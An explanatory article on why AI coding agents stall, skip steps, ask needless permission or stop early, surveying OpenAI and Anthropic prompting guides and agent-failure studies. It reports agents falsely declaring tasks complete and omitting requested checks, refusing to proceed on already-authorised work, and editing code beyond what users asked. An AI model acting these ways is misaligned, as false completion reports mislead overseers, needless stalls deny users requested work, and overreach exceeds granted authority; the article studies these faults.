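# When AI coding agents stall, skip steps or wait to be told to continue

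## How a coding agent acts, asks or stops

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading code, editing it and running commands over many steps. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Cursor and Devin. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports back, often without further help.

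Coding agents also stop when they should carry on. An agent may say it will update the tests, then do nothing until someone types "continue". It may answer "yes" to "can you fix this?" and leave the code unchanged. It may skip a check the developer asked for, or ask permission to do what the developer has just told it to do. Someone at the keyboard loses a few seconds and some patience each time, but someone who left the agent running overnight may find that it stopped after two minutes. How much work people can hand over therefore depends on how an agent ends its runs as well as how well it writes code.

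### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and determines when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this, and other vendors' harnesses work in much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file or make an edit. If it does, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. When an output contains no tool call, the harness shows the text to the user and returns control to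 them.

That last rule causes much of the trouble. Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that one output can hold text, tool calls or both. Writing "Next I will update the tests" is harmless if the edit follows in the same output, but without a tool call it ends the run, because the harness checks only for tool calls and ignores what the text says.

Vendors use the word "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's closing message, and it has that meaning from here on. Anthropic and GitHub use it for a single pass through the loop, which is better called a step.

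GitHub's *The agent loop* distinguishes between the loop ending and the task being complete. Copilot CLI always emits a signal when the loop ends, which GitHub describes as mechanical, meaning that it shows only that the agent has stopped. A separate signal shows that the model has marked the task complete, but in ordinary chat the model may never send it. Copilot's autopilot mode, designed to run without a user at hand, doesn't always stop when the loop ends. If the model hasn't marked the task complete, the harness inserts a message telling it to stop planning and start implementing, then restarts the loop. This helps when an agent stops without marking the task complete, but does less when it marks the task complete by mistake, because the completion signal is still the model's own report.

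### One small task, five failures

Suppose a developer types: "Can you rename `parse_date` to `parse_timestamp`, update its callers and run the tests?" A good run looks like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call that searches the project for `parse_date`. The harness runs the search and returns the definition in `dates.py` and one call each in `billing.py`, `reports.py` and `export.py`.
2. The model outputs four edits. The harness makes them and returns a confirmation.
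3. The model outputs a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the result: every test passes.
4. The model outputs a message with no tool call, saying that it renamed the function, updated three callers and ran the tests successfully. The turn ends.

The same task can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Failure | The agent's last message | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing without acting | "I've renamed the function. Next I will update the callers." | New name in `dates.py`, three broken callers |
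| Answering a request as if it were a question | "Yes, I can do that. The function has three callers." | No change |
| Asking needless permission | "I found three callers. Shall I go ahead and update them?" | No change |
| Leaving out a step | "I renamed the function and updated its three callers." | Edits complete, no test run |
| Finishing early | "Done! The rename is complete." | `export.py` still calls the old name |

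A coding agent stalls when it hands back control with the task unfinished, even though nothing is blocking it and it hasn't claimed to be done. It might announce an action without taking it, answer "yes" without making the edit, or ask for permission it doesn't need. The developer can see the stall from the agent's message and type "go on". An early finish, in which the agent declares the task done while requested work is missing, can stay hidden until the code fails, for example when `export.py` crashes.

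A skipped step is harder to classify. The message in the table is true, but it doesn't mention the tests, and the developer has to notice the omission. If the agent had added "everything you asked for is done", the same run would also count as an early finish. Because of this overlap, two people counting failures in the same transcripts could reach different totals. The overlap also affects the choice of remedy, because a nudge to continue may fix a stall, but an early finish calls for something that inspects the work, such as a stop hook. This is a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn, and it can make the agent keep working.

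Published classifications of agent failures divide them a little differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds. Its "premature termination" covers both stalls and early finishes, and its "instruction unfollowing" would cover the missing test run. Its "action mismatch" includes cases where the agent never takes an action that the previous step called for, which fits the agent that announces an edit and makes none. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of exception drawn from a review of 55 studies, including "Stopping Too Early". Neither list has a separate entry for needless requests for permission or for the empty "yes".

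Sorting real transcripts into such categories is hard, even for strong models. When Bi and colleagues had models diagnose failed runs from their records, the best, GPT-5.1, reached 18.15% accuracy without the structured method the paper proposes. Some of the test material came from successful runs with injected faults, so it is useful for testing diagnosis but doesn't show how often agents stop early in ordinary use.

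### When stopping is right

Some stops look like these failures but have other causes. If the rename breaks a test and the agent reports that it tried several repairs and none worked, it stopped because of inability. If the harness denies permission to run the test command, the agent is blocked. Anthropic says that its model then receives the rejection as the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Replying with only "continue" is a rough way to tell a stall from inability, because an agent that then finishes the job could have done so before.

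*Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes that Anthropic's programming interface attaches to every response. One code marks a refusal by safety classifiers, and others mark an output that hit a length limit or filled the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). A response that ends naturally gets the code `end_turn`. A harness can therefore use the codes to automatically distinguish a stall from a truncation or a classifier's refusal, but not from a success. All five messages in the table would carry `end_turn`, and so would the honest report that every test passes.

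An agent ought to ask when a request could mean more than one thing. For example, a developer might mention `parse_date` in a project that contains two functions with that name. Zhou and colleagues call this context ambiguity, where the goal is clear but its object is not. They distinguish it from an ambiguous goal, as when a music student tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow" and might mean the playback or the pace of the lessons. If the agent guesses in either case, it may do good work on the wrong thing.

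Under the sample instructions in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, the model needs no permission for work that is reversible or read-only, or that the user has already authorised or strongly implied. It should ask before deploying a change, merging it or publishing a site, but only after finishing all the preparation, so that the user approves a concrete result. By this standard, "Shall I go ahead and update them?" is an unnecessary question, because the edits are easy to undo and the developer had already asked for them.

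Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, put a similar thought into a formula, which they take from older work by Horvitz on when software should interrupt people. Slightly simplified, the agent should choose the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U(o)] - \text{Cost}_{\text{int}}(s, a)$$

where $o$ is what follows from action $a$, $U$ is how useful that is to the developer, $s$ is what the developer is doing at the moment, and the last term is the cost of breaking in on it. That cost can be large. They cite a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during bug fixing, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Asking which `parse_date` to rename may well be worth that. Asking whether to do what the developer just requested gains almost nothing, since the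 answer is already in the prompt. The formula is a proposal with no experiment behind it, and Bui and Evangelopoulos found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation describes a meaningful calculation of the cost of interrupting.

The same paper distinguishes autonomy from proactivity, which people confuse when they complain that an agent lacks initiative. It defines autonomy as acting without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act with no explicit prompt. An agent that finds the call in `export.py` and fixes it without a reminder is carrying out its given task, while one that notices poor time-zone handling in `dates.py` and opens a proposal to rewrite it is setting itself a new task. The cases that follow are about initiative within a given task. A user may want an agent to always finish the rename but not to touch the time zones. Even within its task,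 an agent can over-persist, which means it keeps working after the evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress. Instructions that cure stalling might plausibly encourage this.

### Why a model might stop

There are several candidate explanations, and more than one can be true of the same stop.

The most general cause is training on conversation. Chat models learn from dialogues in which the assistant replies and then the other person speaks. In a chat, it is fine to give a short answer and offer to do more, but in the middle of a rename the same habit makes the agent stall. This explanation is inferred from what the training data look like, and there is little direct evidence for it. Anthropic documents a similar effect on a smaller scale, within a single prompt and without any training. If a developer's software adds text after each tool result, the prompt shows the user speaking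 after every tool call, and the model follows the pattern by ending its turn, sometimes with an empty response of two or three tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This shows that where a model stops can depend on the pattern of earlier turns in the conversation.

Training rewards may also make agents stop. Developers train models by scoring their outputs, and scoring that favours caution or checking with the user would probably make a model hand back control more often. The closest a vendor has come to confirming this is OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI says in its guide that it designed the model to be a better collaborator, which makes it more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and that this can make it stop where a user expects it to persist. OpenAI does not say what training produced the behaviour, so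 the guide is good evidence that some stopping follows from a deliberate choice, but much weaker evidence that rewards cause it.

The wording of the prompt may also be the cause, and developers can check this themselves. An agent's prompt contains far more than the user's message. Codex inserts instructions on when to ask for permission to run a command, and many projects add files such as "skills", which hold guidance for particular kinds of work. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and block work early. In the rename, one forgotten line saying "confirm before changing shared code" could cause a pause. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the line behind any pause. This shows the developer where to look, though a model's account of its own behaviour is not always right.

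Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, is a fourth possible cause. Lower effort saves time and money, but it seems likely to make a model miss a caller or hand the task back sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends raising the effort to reduce clarifying questions and other returns to the user. It pairs this with a persistence instruction, which tells the agent to keep working until the task is complete, so the advice doesn't show which of the two reduces those returns. OpenAI's general guide to reasoning models tells developers to use effort for tuning, not as the main way to recover quality.

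Finally, the harness may be at fault. OpenAI recommends that developers using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 label each of the model's messages as either commentary or a final answer. If the harness drops these labels when it sends the conversation back to the model, a remark such as "I'll inspect the logs" can count as a final answer. OpenAI lists early stopping as one result. To the user, this looks the same as a model announcing work and not doing it. The harness can also lose instructions. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If an agent never runs the tests, the request to run them may no longer be in its prompt.

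Telling these explanations apart requires comparing runs that differ in only one way, such as the same model in a different harness or the same prompt at a higher effort setting. The transcript of a single stalled run is rarely enough to identify the cause.

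## OpenAI's instructions to keep going, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI writes prompting guides for developers who build on its models. Since April 2025, its guides for at least eight models have included advice on keeping the model from handing work back too soon. The guides are useful evidence of the fault, because OpenAI trains the models and has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But they don't show how often it happens, because OpenAI writes only that a model "may" end early or "sometimes" does.

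### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, does no hidden reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends adding three reminders to every agent's prompt. The two-sentence persistence reminder tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end its turn only when it is sure the problem is solved. The tool-calling reminder tells the model to open files instead of guessing when it is unsure about a file or the project's layout. The planning reminder, which OpenAI marks as optional, tells the model to write out a plan before each tool call and reflect on the results of earlier calls.

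Only the persistence reminder is directly about stopping. The tool-calling reminder may also help, since every tool call keeps the loop running. The planning reminder might even hurt, because a model that writes out its next step may stop there instead of taking it. OpenAI had evidently seen this happen. In the longer prompt it used for its own tests, OpenAI tells GPT-4.1 to "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn" whenever the model says it is going to make one.

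The guide includes one response to that longer prompt, for a bug report consisting of one misspelt word, "Typerror...". GPT-4.1 replied that this was too vague to start debugging, listed the information it needed, gave a plan and proposed to start by listing the contents of the project folder. The same output included the command to do so. Without it, the user would have seen only a request for more information.

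### What "close to 20%" means

OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%". In this benchmark, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and the project's code, and its fix counts if the code then passes tests the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI's best score for GPT-4.1, using the longer prompt, was 55%.

The 20% could be a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If 55% is the score with the reminders, a gain of 20 points would put the score without them at about 35%, while a relative gain of 20% would put it at about 46%, a difference of only nine points. OpenAI also writes that explicit planning raised the pass rate "by 4%", which is ambiguous in the same way, and a later edition, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, repeats both figures without clarifying them. It is safer to assume the smaller gain.

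OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for the persistence reminder. Subtracting the 4% for planning wouldn't give one, because the reminders may overlap or reinforce each other. OpenAI ran the test itself, in its own harness, and doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error. Nobody can tell from the gain how many stalls were prevented, because the score counts only correct fixes. An agent that announces an edit and stops gets zero, the same as one that works for an hour and submits a wrong fix.

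### Beast Mode

Developers who used GPT-4.1 in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, soon ran into the same behaviour. Holland (2025) wrote in *Introducing Beast Mode 3.1* that the model "likes to say it's going to do things and then just not do them". To counter this, he wrote a long prompt called Beast Mode, which users could install as a custom chat mode. It became well known enough that the editor's release notes included a link for importing it. Part of the appeal was that GPT-4.1 was fast, while GitHub's Copilot capped the number of requests to Anthropic's slower Claude models.

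Holland copied much of Beast Mode from OpenAI's test prompt and added emphasis. By his count, it tells the model in about eight different ways to keep working until the problem is solved. He found that this helped, but GPT-4.1 still tried to end its turn before the job was done. Requiring the model to write a to-do list at the start and update it as it went made "a pretty big difference". Holland guessed that having to keep reporting its progress made the model more likely to finish. The list also puts the remaining work back into the prompt after every step, which might explain the effect just as well. He published no measurements for either the repeated instructions or the list.

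Most users who commented on Holland's *4.1 Beast Mode v2*, an earlier version, in July 2025 thought it much better than the default. But one wrote that "sometimes GPT 4.1 will terminate the turn while insisting that it does not", and another had to type "go on" after each step.

Some of their trouble came from the tool configuration, not the model's habits. The Beast Mode file began with a list of the tools the model could use. In a preview version of the editor, a bug left the model with no tools if this list was missing. Several users of other versions had the opposite problem and could get edits only by deleting the list. One of them reported that with the list in place, the agent "says its going to make edits but never does". Holland had described the same symptom, but here removing one line of configuration cured it, and another instruction to keep going would not have addressed the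 cause.

### Did GPT-4.1 already have the ability?

OpenAI's reminders contain no facts about the code to be fixed. If they raise the score by even nine problems in a hundred, GPT-4.1 was probably already able to solve those problems, and its default behaviour kept it from doing so. OpenAI's description supports this. The company says it trained the model on a diverse range of agent runs, yet it describes the reminders as transforming the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a much more "eager" agent. That also fits the explanation that models stop early because of habits learned from conversation.

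In *Fast, Cheap, or Smart*, the developer kangax reports that GPT-4.1, without OpenAI's reminders, often told him what to do instead of doing it. After he pasted the recommended text into his coding agent's rules file, things got "much better". With the same text, GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, still lacked initiative and couldn't work through a problem, though it managed small jobs such as removing unused variables. The comparison was informal, and kangax counted nothing, but it is consistent with the inference that the prompt brings out an ability that only the larger model has. If the text itself supplied the ability, it should have helped the smaller model more.

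The inference is weaker for the planning reminder. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning stage, so it can work through a problem before acting only by writing a plan, which OpenAI compares to "thinking out loud". If GPT-4.1 solves a problem only after writing a plan, it may have been unable to solve it without one, in which case the reminder changed what the model could do as well as when it stopped. Holland's experience also complicates the inference. One clear sentence should be enough to switch off a simple default, but eight did not switch off early stopping, so it looks more like a tendency that text can weaken.

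Whether the default is "wrong" also depends on where people use the model, since the same behavior suits a chat window. A better test would run the same problems with each reminder on its own, count the runs that ended with no fix and nothing blocking them, and then send "continue" to see how many the model could complete. OpenAI's guide doesn't report these results. The evidence supports the inference for some of GPT-4.1's gain, but doesn't show how much.

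### More and less eagerness in GPT-5

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to treat initiative as something developers could increase or reduce. It calls the balance between acting proactively and waiting for explicit guidance "agentic eagerness".

OpenAI had to urge GPT-4.1 to keep going, but it offers ways to make GPT-5 less eager. It suggests lowering the reasoning effort and telling the model when it has searched enough, for example once it can name the exact content to change. A stricter sample prompt allows at most two tool calls. OpenAI recommends pairing such limits with permission to proceed on an answer that "might not be fully correct", because GPT-5 otherwise tends to keep gathering information.

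The sample prompt for more eagerness repeats the GPT-4.1 persistence reminder almost word for word, then extends it. It instructs GPT-5 never to stop because it is uncertain and not to ask the user to confirm an assumption. GPT-5 should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, carry on and record the choice for the user to read afterwards. The GPT-4.1 reminder was meant to prevent the model from ending its turn too soon, and this version also rules out questions.

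OpenAI tells the model not to ask because it "can always adjust later", which is true of renaming a function but not of deleting the only copy of a file. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI advises developers to set different thresholds for different tools, so that it takes much less uncertainty for the agent to ask before deleting a file than before searching for text. The sample persistence prompt doesn't include this exception, so a developer who copied only that prompt would be telling the agent not to ask in either case.

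When Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release, the model sometimes interrupted longer tasks to check with the user before acting. Cursor's more precise remedy was to explain in the prompt that the editor shows the agent's changes as proposals, which the user can reject, so the agent should make the changes and let the user judge the result. The model then asked less often. Its earlier questions may have been sensible, since nothing in the prompt had shown that its edits were easy to undo.

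Cursor also had to soften an older section of its prompt, which told the model to be "THOROUGH" and get the "FULL picture" before replying. This had worked well with earlier models, but on small tasks it made GPT-5 search repeatedly for things it already knew. An instruction that corrects one model's fault can therefore cause the opposite fault in the next. The softer wording fixed the problem.

### GPT-5.1 and the return of early stopping

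OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* is where the company most plainly admits that a model can stop too early. On long tasks, it says, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, "may end prematurely without reaching a complete solution". It adds that the behaviour is "promptable", meaning that instructions can change it.

The guide gives a partial explanation. OpenAI had adjusted GPT-5.1 to use far fewer tokens on easy requests, and says the model can be too concise as a result, at the expense of completeness. By contrast, OpenAI's sample prompt instructs the model to act as an "autonomous senior pair-programmer" who implements and tests a change without waiting for further prompts, and even to treat some yes/no questions as requests for action.

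OpenAI also reports that in its tests, GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning setting sometimes led to runs that ended too early. This is more direct evidence that reasoning effort affects stopping than the advice in the GPT-5 guide, but without figures for the same tasks at higher settings, we can't tell how large the effect is. OpenAI recommends similar reminders for GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

For longer jobs, OpenAI recommends a planning tool that works much like Holland's to-do list. The model records two to five milestones before it starts and marks each one as it goes. It may end its turn only when nothing on the list is pending or in progress. It can cancel or defer an item if it gives a brief reason, so a list with no open items doesn't prove that the work is complete, but a developer can see which parts the agent dropped. OpenAI's sample instructions also forbid the model to promise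 an optional check, such as a test run, unless it will carry it out in the same session.

### Shorter prompts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued to publish persistence instructions in 2026. The GPT-5.4 guide included a rule against stopping early when another tool call would probably help, according to *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*. With GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI started telling developers to discard old instructions.

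OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, that detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends describing the desired result, the constraints and the conditions for stopping, then letting the model choose how to get there. It advises using words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" only for rules without exceptions, and writing decision rules for judgement calls, such as when to ask a question or keep iterating. By this standard, "NEVER end your turn" in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompt was poor style, although it may have suited that model.

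The remaining persistence instructions are mild. One sample prompt instructs GPT-5.5 to prefer making progress over asking for clarification when a request is clear enough to attempt, and to ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. Another lists the tests and checks to run after a change and instructs the model to explain if it can't run them.

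OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of the company's internal coding-agent tests, setups with leaner prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less. OpenAI again doesn't say whether the improvement in scores is relative or in points. It calls the ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. The accompanying advice covers several changes at once, including removing repeated instructions, cutting examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The figures therefore count against repeating a persistence instruction eight times, but they don't show that removing it altogether helps.

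Repetition can also cause needless questions. OpenAI warns that phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval", if repeated through a prompt, can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe and expected actions. It recommends a short policy, kept in one place, that ties the agent's authority to the kind of request:

| The user asks the agent to | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Answer, explain, review, diagnose or plan | Inspect the material and report, without making changes |
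| Change, build or fix | Make the local changes and run harmless checks without asking |
| Do anything that involves purchases, destructive actions, writing to outside systems or a material expansion of the task | Ask for confirmation first |

This policy is more useful than a general order to persist because it also covers when the agent should stop. But it relies on the model to sort requests correctly, and "Can you look at why the tests fail?" might be a request for a diagnosis or a repair.

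### GPT-6.2 still waits

The advice to keep going grew longer again with the GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to stop and ask than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to an account of OpenAI's guide by KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. Some of its questions don't affect the main result, and the user can only reply with something like "use your judgment". As a remedy, KOCPC describes telling the model which assumptions it may make by itself, instead of forbidding all questions.

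In *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these guides, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "may propose a next step and wait for confirmation" when the user's intent is unclear. It advises developers to give the model room to make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks. The guide is undated, but OpenAI launched the model on 17 November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), so it probably dates from then or shortly afterwards.

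Weak performance on long tasks is an unlikely explanation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but the result suggests that a model can get better at long tasks and still wait for permission to continue them.

The persistence reminder for GPT-4.1 was 37 words long. The sample prompts on task completion for GPT-6.2 total about 350 words, though OpenAI doesn't expect developers to use them all. One lists endings to avoid, including a plan, a suggested next step and a request for a routine decision. If the model is about to end its turn with one of these, it should do the work instead, provided it is authorised to. It should stop to clarify only when the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user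 has a decision to make or the next action is destructive or irreversible. Another, stricter prompt rules out both partial answers and offers to do the work "unless there is no way you can proceed".

OpenAI also suggests changing the harness by adding a tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question without ending its turn, then continue with any work that doesn't depend on the reply. In the earlier example of a project with two functions called `parse_date`, the agent could ask which one to rename and set up the tests while it waits. The question still interrupts the user, but the whole job no longer stops if the user is away.

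These guides are not enough to tell whether OpenAI had nearly solved early stopping by GPT-5.6 and then brought it back with GPT-6. "May end prematurely" could describe one run in five or one in five hundred, and OpenAI might drop a warning because the fault became rarer or because another complaint became more pressing. The behaviour also differs between models. GPT-4.1 announced actions and didn't take them, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra proposes a step and waits when it is unsure what the user wants. Comparing them would require counts of unfinished runs on the same tasks, such as the benchmark NL2Repo-Bench provides for GPT-5.

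## When a yes/no question gets an answer and no action

A user asks a coding agent, "Should we rename `parse_date`?" The agent replies, "Yes, the new name would be clearer", and ends its turn without changing any code. That is enough if the user wanted an opinion, but if they wanted the rename, the agent has stalled and they have to write again to get it. The same question can be a request for either, so the agent has to work out which one the user wants from the wording and the circumstances.

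### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

In the sample persistence prompt in its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), OpenAI tells the model that if the user asks "should we do x?" and the answer is yes, it "should also go ahead and perform the action". OpenAI adds that it is "very bad to leave the user hanging" and make them follow up with "please do it". The model should also assume that the user wants the change when a directive is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI keeps the same wording in its current documentation for GPT-5.1.

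OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 needed this sentence. It may be because the model is brief on easy requests, and a yes/no question looks like the easiest kind.

Under this instruction, the agent makes the edit as soon as it agrees with the idea, which takes the decision away from a user who may have asked "should we?" to get advice first. The word "also" means the agent must still answer the question. If it renamed the function without answering, the user wouldn't know whether it had considered the question.

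OpenAI didn't keep the "should we do x?" sentence in all its later prompts. The starter prompt in its *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for its coding models, repeats much of the surrounding text but omits that sentence. It instead requires every run to end with a concrete edit, or with an explicit blocker and a targeted question. Taken literally, that would stop the agent from simply answering a question, although the prompt makes exceptions for code reviews and for plans the user asks for. OpenAI says it optimised the prompt on internal tests for several qualities, including bias for action. Automated tests have no user who might object to an unwanted edit, and OpenAI notes that in actual use "more clarification may be desirable".

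OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, by contrast, leans toward answering without acting. To stop the model from adding features to web pages, its sample prompt tells GPT-5.2 to implement only what the user requests and to choose the simplest valid interpretation of an ambiguous instruction. The simplest interpretation of "should we rename it?" is arguably that the user is asking a question. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI doesn't mention yes/no questions and asks for "reasonable, reversible assumptions". Whether to act then depends more on how easily the user can undo the action than on how they phrased the message.

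Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current Claude models, describes a similar problem. A user who writes "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they meant Claude to make the changes. Anthropic recommends naming the action, as in "Change this function to improve its performance." It is hard to call Claude's response a mistake, since the user did ask for suggestions.

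Anthropic offers two optional prompts that let developers choose in advance whether Claude should act on ambiguous requests or only answer them. One tells Claude to implement changes by default and, if the user's intent is unclear, to infer the most useful likely action and proceed. The other tells it not to change files unless the user clearly instructs it to, and to respond to ambiguous messages with information, research and recommendations. The same message could therefore produce an edit in one product and advice in another. Anthropic warns that forceful wording written for an older model may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too often, and Cursor found a similar problem with GPT-5.

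### Why "can you" is usually a request

In philosophy of language, a speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asking, ordering or promising. People can use the same words to perform different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. In a direct speech act, the form of the sentence matches what the speaker is doing. *Classic Speech Act Theoretic Approaches*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, gives the example of "Open the window", said as a request. "Can you open the window?" has the form of a question about ability, but people normally use it to make the same request.

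John Searle's 1975 paper "Indirect Speech Acts" explains how a question can work as a request. A request makes sense only if the hearer can do the thing, the speaker wants it done, and the hearer would be doing it in the future. A speaker can therefore make a request indirectly by asking about one of these conditions or stating that it holds. "Can you run the tests?" asks about ability, "Will you run the tests?" asks about the future act, and "I'd like you to run the tests" states the speaker's wish. The hearer recognises the request because the literal question would be pointless. For example, a developer who has been watching an agent run commands already knows that it can run another.

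Philosophers still argue over whether "can you pass the salt?" is both a question and a request, or only a question that works as a request. Either way, a person who hears "yes" but doesn't get the salt has the same complaint.

With "Should we", the user asks whether the action is a good idea rather than about any of these conditions, and may really not know. The agent's answer is useful even if nothing else happens, so the user could plausibly want only an answer. The question can still be a request, because people also ask for things by pointing to the reasons for them. "Shouldn't we run the tests before merging?" sounds like a request to run them, and so does "Should we do it, then?" after the user has spent ten minutes arguing for the change.

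| Message | What it literally asks | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you run the tests?" | Whether the agent is able to | A test run |
| "Will you update the callers?" | Whether the agent is going to | The edits |
| "Do the tests pass?" | A fact about the code | A test run and the result |
| "Can you suggest some changes?" | Whether the agent is able to suggest them | Suggestions, possibly edits |
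| "Should we rename `parse_date`?" | Whether it is a good idea | An opinion, possibly the rename |
| "Can you reach the production database?" | Whether the agent has access | Often just a yes or no |

"Do the tests pass?" is a real question, but the agent can't answer it reliably without running them. For such cases, OpenAI's Codex prompt includes a rule that the agent should run a command if that will answer a simple request, such as asking for the time. The database question shows that "can you" doesn't always mean the user wants action. A user setting up a new agent may only want to check its permissions, and would be alarmed if it started running queries.

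OpenAI's GPT-5.1 example uses "should we", which is harder to interpret than "can you". This may mean the model already handled "can you" well enough, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

### Tests of how models read indirect requests

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) compares how well models and people understand direct and indirect utterances in Korean. Most of the models were significantly less accurate on the indirect ones. Most of the models' errors came from confusing direct and indirect meanings. An agent that takes "can you run the tests?" as a question about its abilities would be making the same kind of error. Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest overall score, did about equally well on both kinds, as did people.

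Models and people both had the most trouble with indirect remarks that state a fact. In a coding session, a user who says "The tests haven't run since Monday" might be hinting that the agent should run them. If people often miss such hints too, users can't reasonably expect an agent to catch every one.

The results are only weak evidence about today's coding agents. Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and the difference between direct and indirect utterances had already disappeared in that model. The test also measured whether models could identify a meaning, not whether they would act on it. An agent might understand that "should we rename it?" could be a request and still wait because its training or prompt makes it cautious. In that case, better comprehension wouldn't help. A direct test of the fault would give agents the same job as a command, a "can you" question and a "should we" question,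 then count how many runs ended in an edit.

### Agents that edit when the user wanted an answer

Many developers have the opposite complaint. They ask why a function works the way it does, and the agent rewrites it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documented this using 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for misalignment, which the paper defined as a breakdown that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. A further check removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human experts examined 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

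In 10.20% of the episodes, or about 1,600, the agent took actions beyond what the developer had asked for. Tang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns in this group. The agent either took a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, or expanded a narrow task, for example by adding infrastructure nobody had requested. They don't report how much of the 10.20% came from misread questions. The percentage also doesn't measure the chance that a question leads to an unwanted edit, because the full set of episodes includes only those where something went wrong.

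The study also can't show which fault is more common. Developers tend to object openly to unwanted edits, so Tang and colleagues expect their method to catch overreach more completely than faults that people work around without comment. A developer who gets a bare "yes" and types "please do it" loses a little time but doesn't necessarily complain, so the method could easily miss the episode. The share of episodes involving overreach fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but this shows only that other kinds of misalignment made up more of the total, not that agents had become too passive.

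Some users object to the instructions themselves. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a paragraph that he says Anthropic builds into Claude Code's prompt. According to the paragraph, the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task, so the agent should take reversible actions without asking. Milco was at his keyboard, so he objects to the false premise as well as the instruction. He learned of the paragraph from the agent, but Claude on his work account denied having it, so he searched the program file. His complaint is reasonable whatever the exact text, because an instruction suited to an overnight run can be a nuisance to someone who is there and wants to discuss the code.

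Users can avoid the guesswork by switching off editing. OpenAI's Codex has a read-only mode for chatting or planning without changes. The harness enforces the limit, so the agent can't make an edit even if it misreads a question as a request. The user has to remember to switch modes, though, and to switch back afterward.

### A rule for deciding whether to act

An agent that can't be sure what the user wants may answer without acting when the user wanted action, so that the user has to follow up, or it may act when the user only wanted an answer, so that the user has to undo the work. Whether it should act depends on how likely and how serious each error is.

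Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action, $d$ the cost of a needless follow-up, and $u$ the cost of undoing an unwanted action. If the agent acts, it causes a cost only when the user didn't want the action, so the expected cost is $(1-p)u$. If it only answers, it causes a cost only when the user did want the action, so the expected cost is $pd$. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)\,u < p\,d$$

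Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $u < p(u+d)$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{u}{u+d}$$

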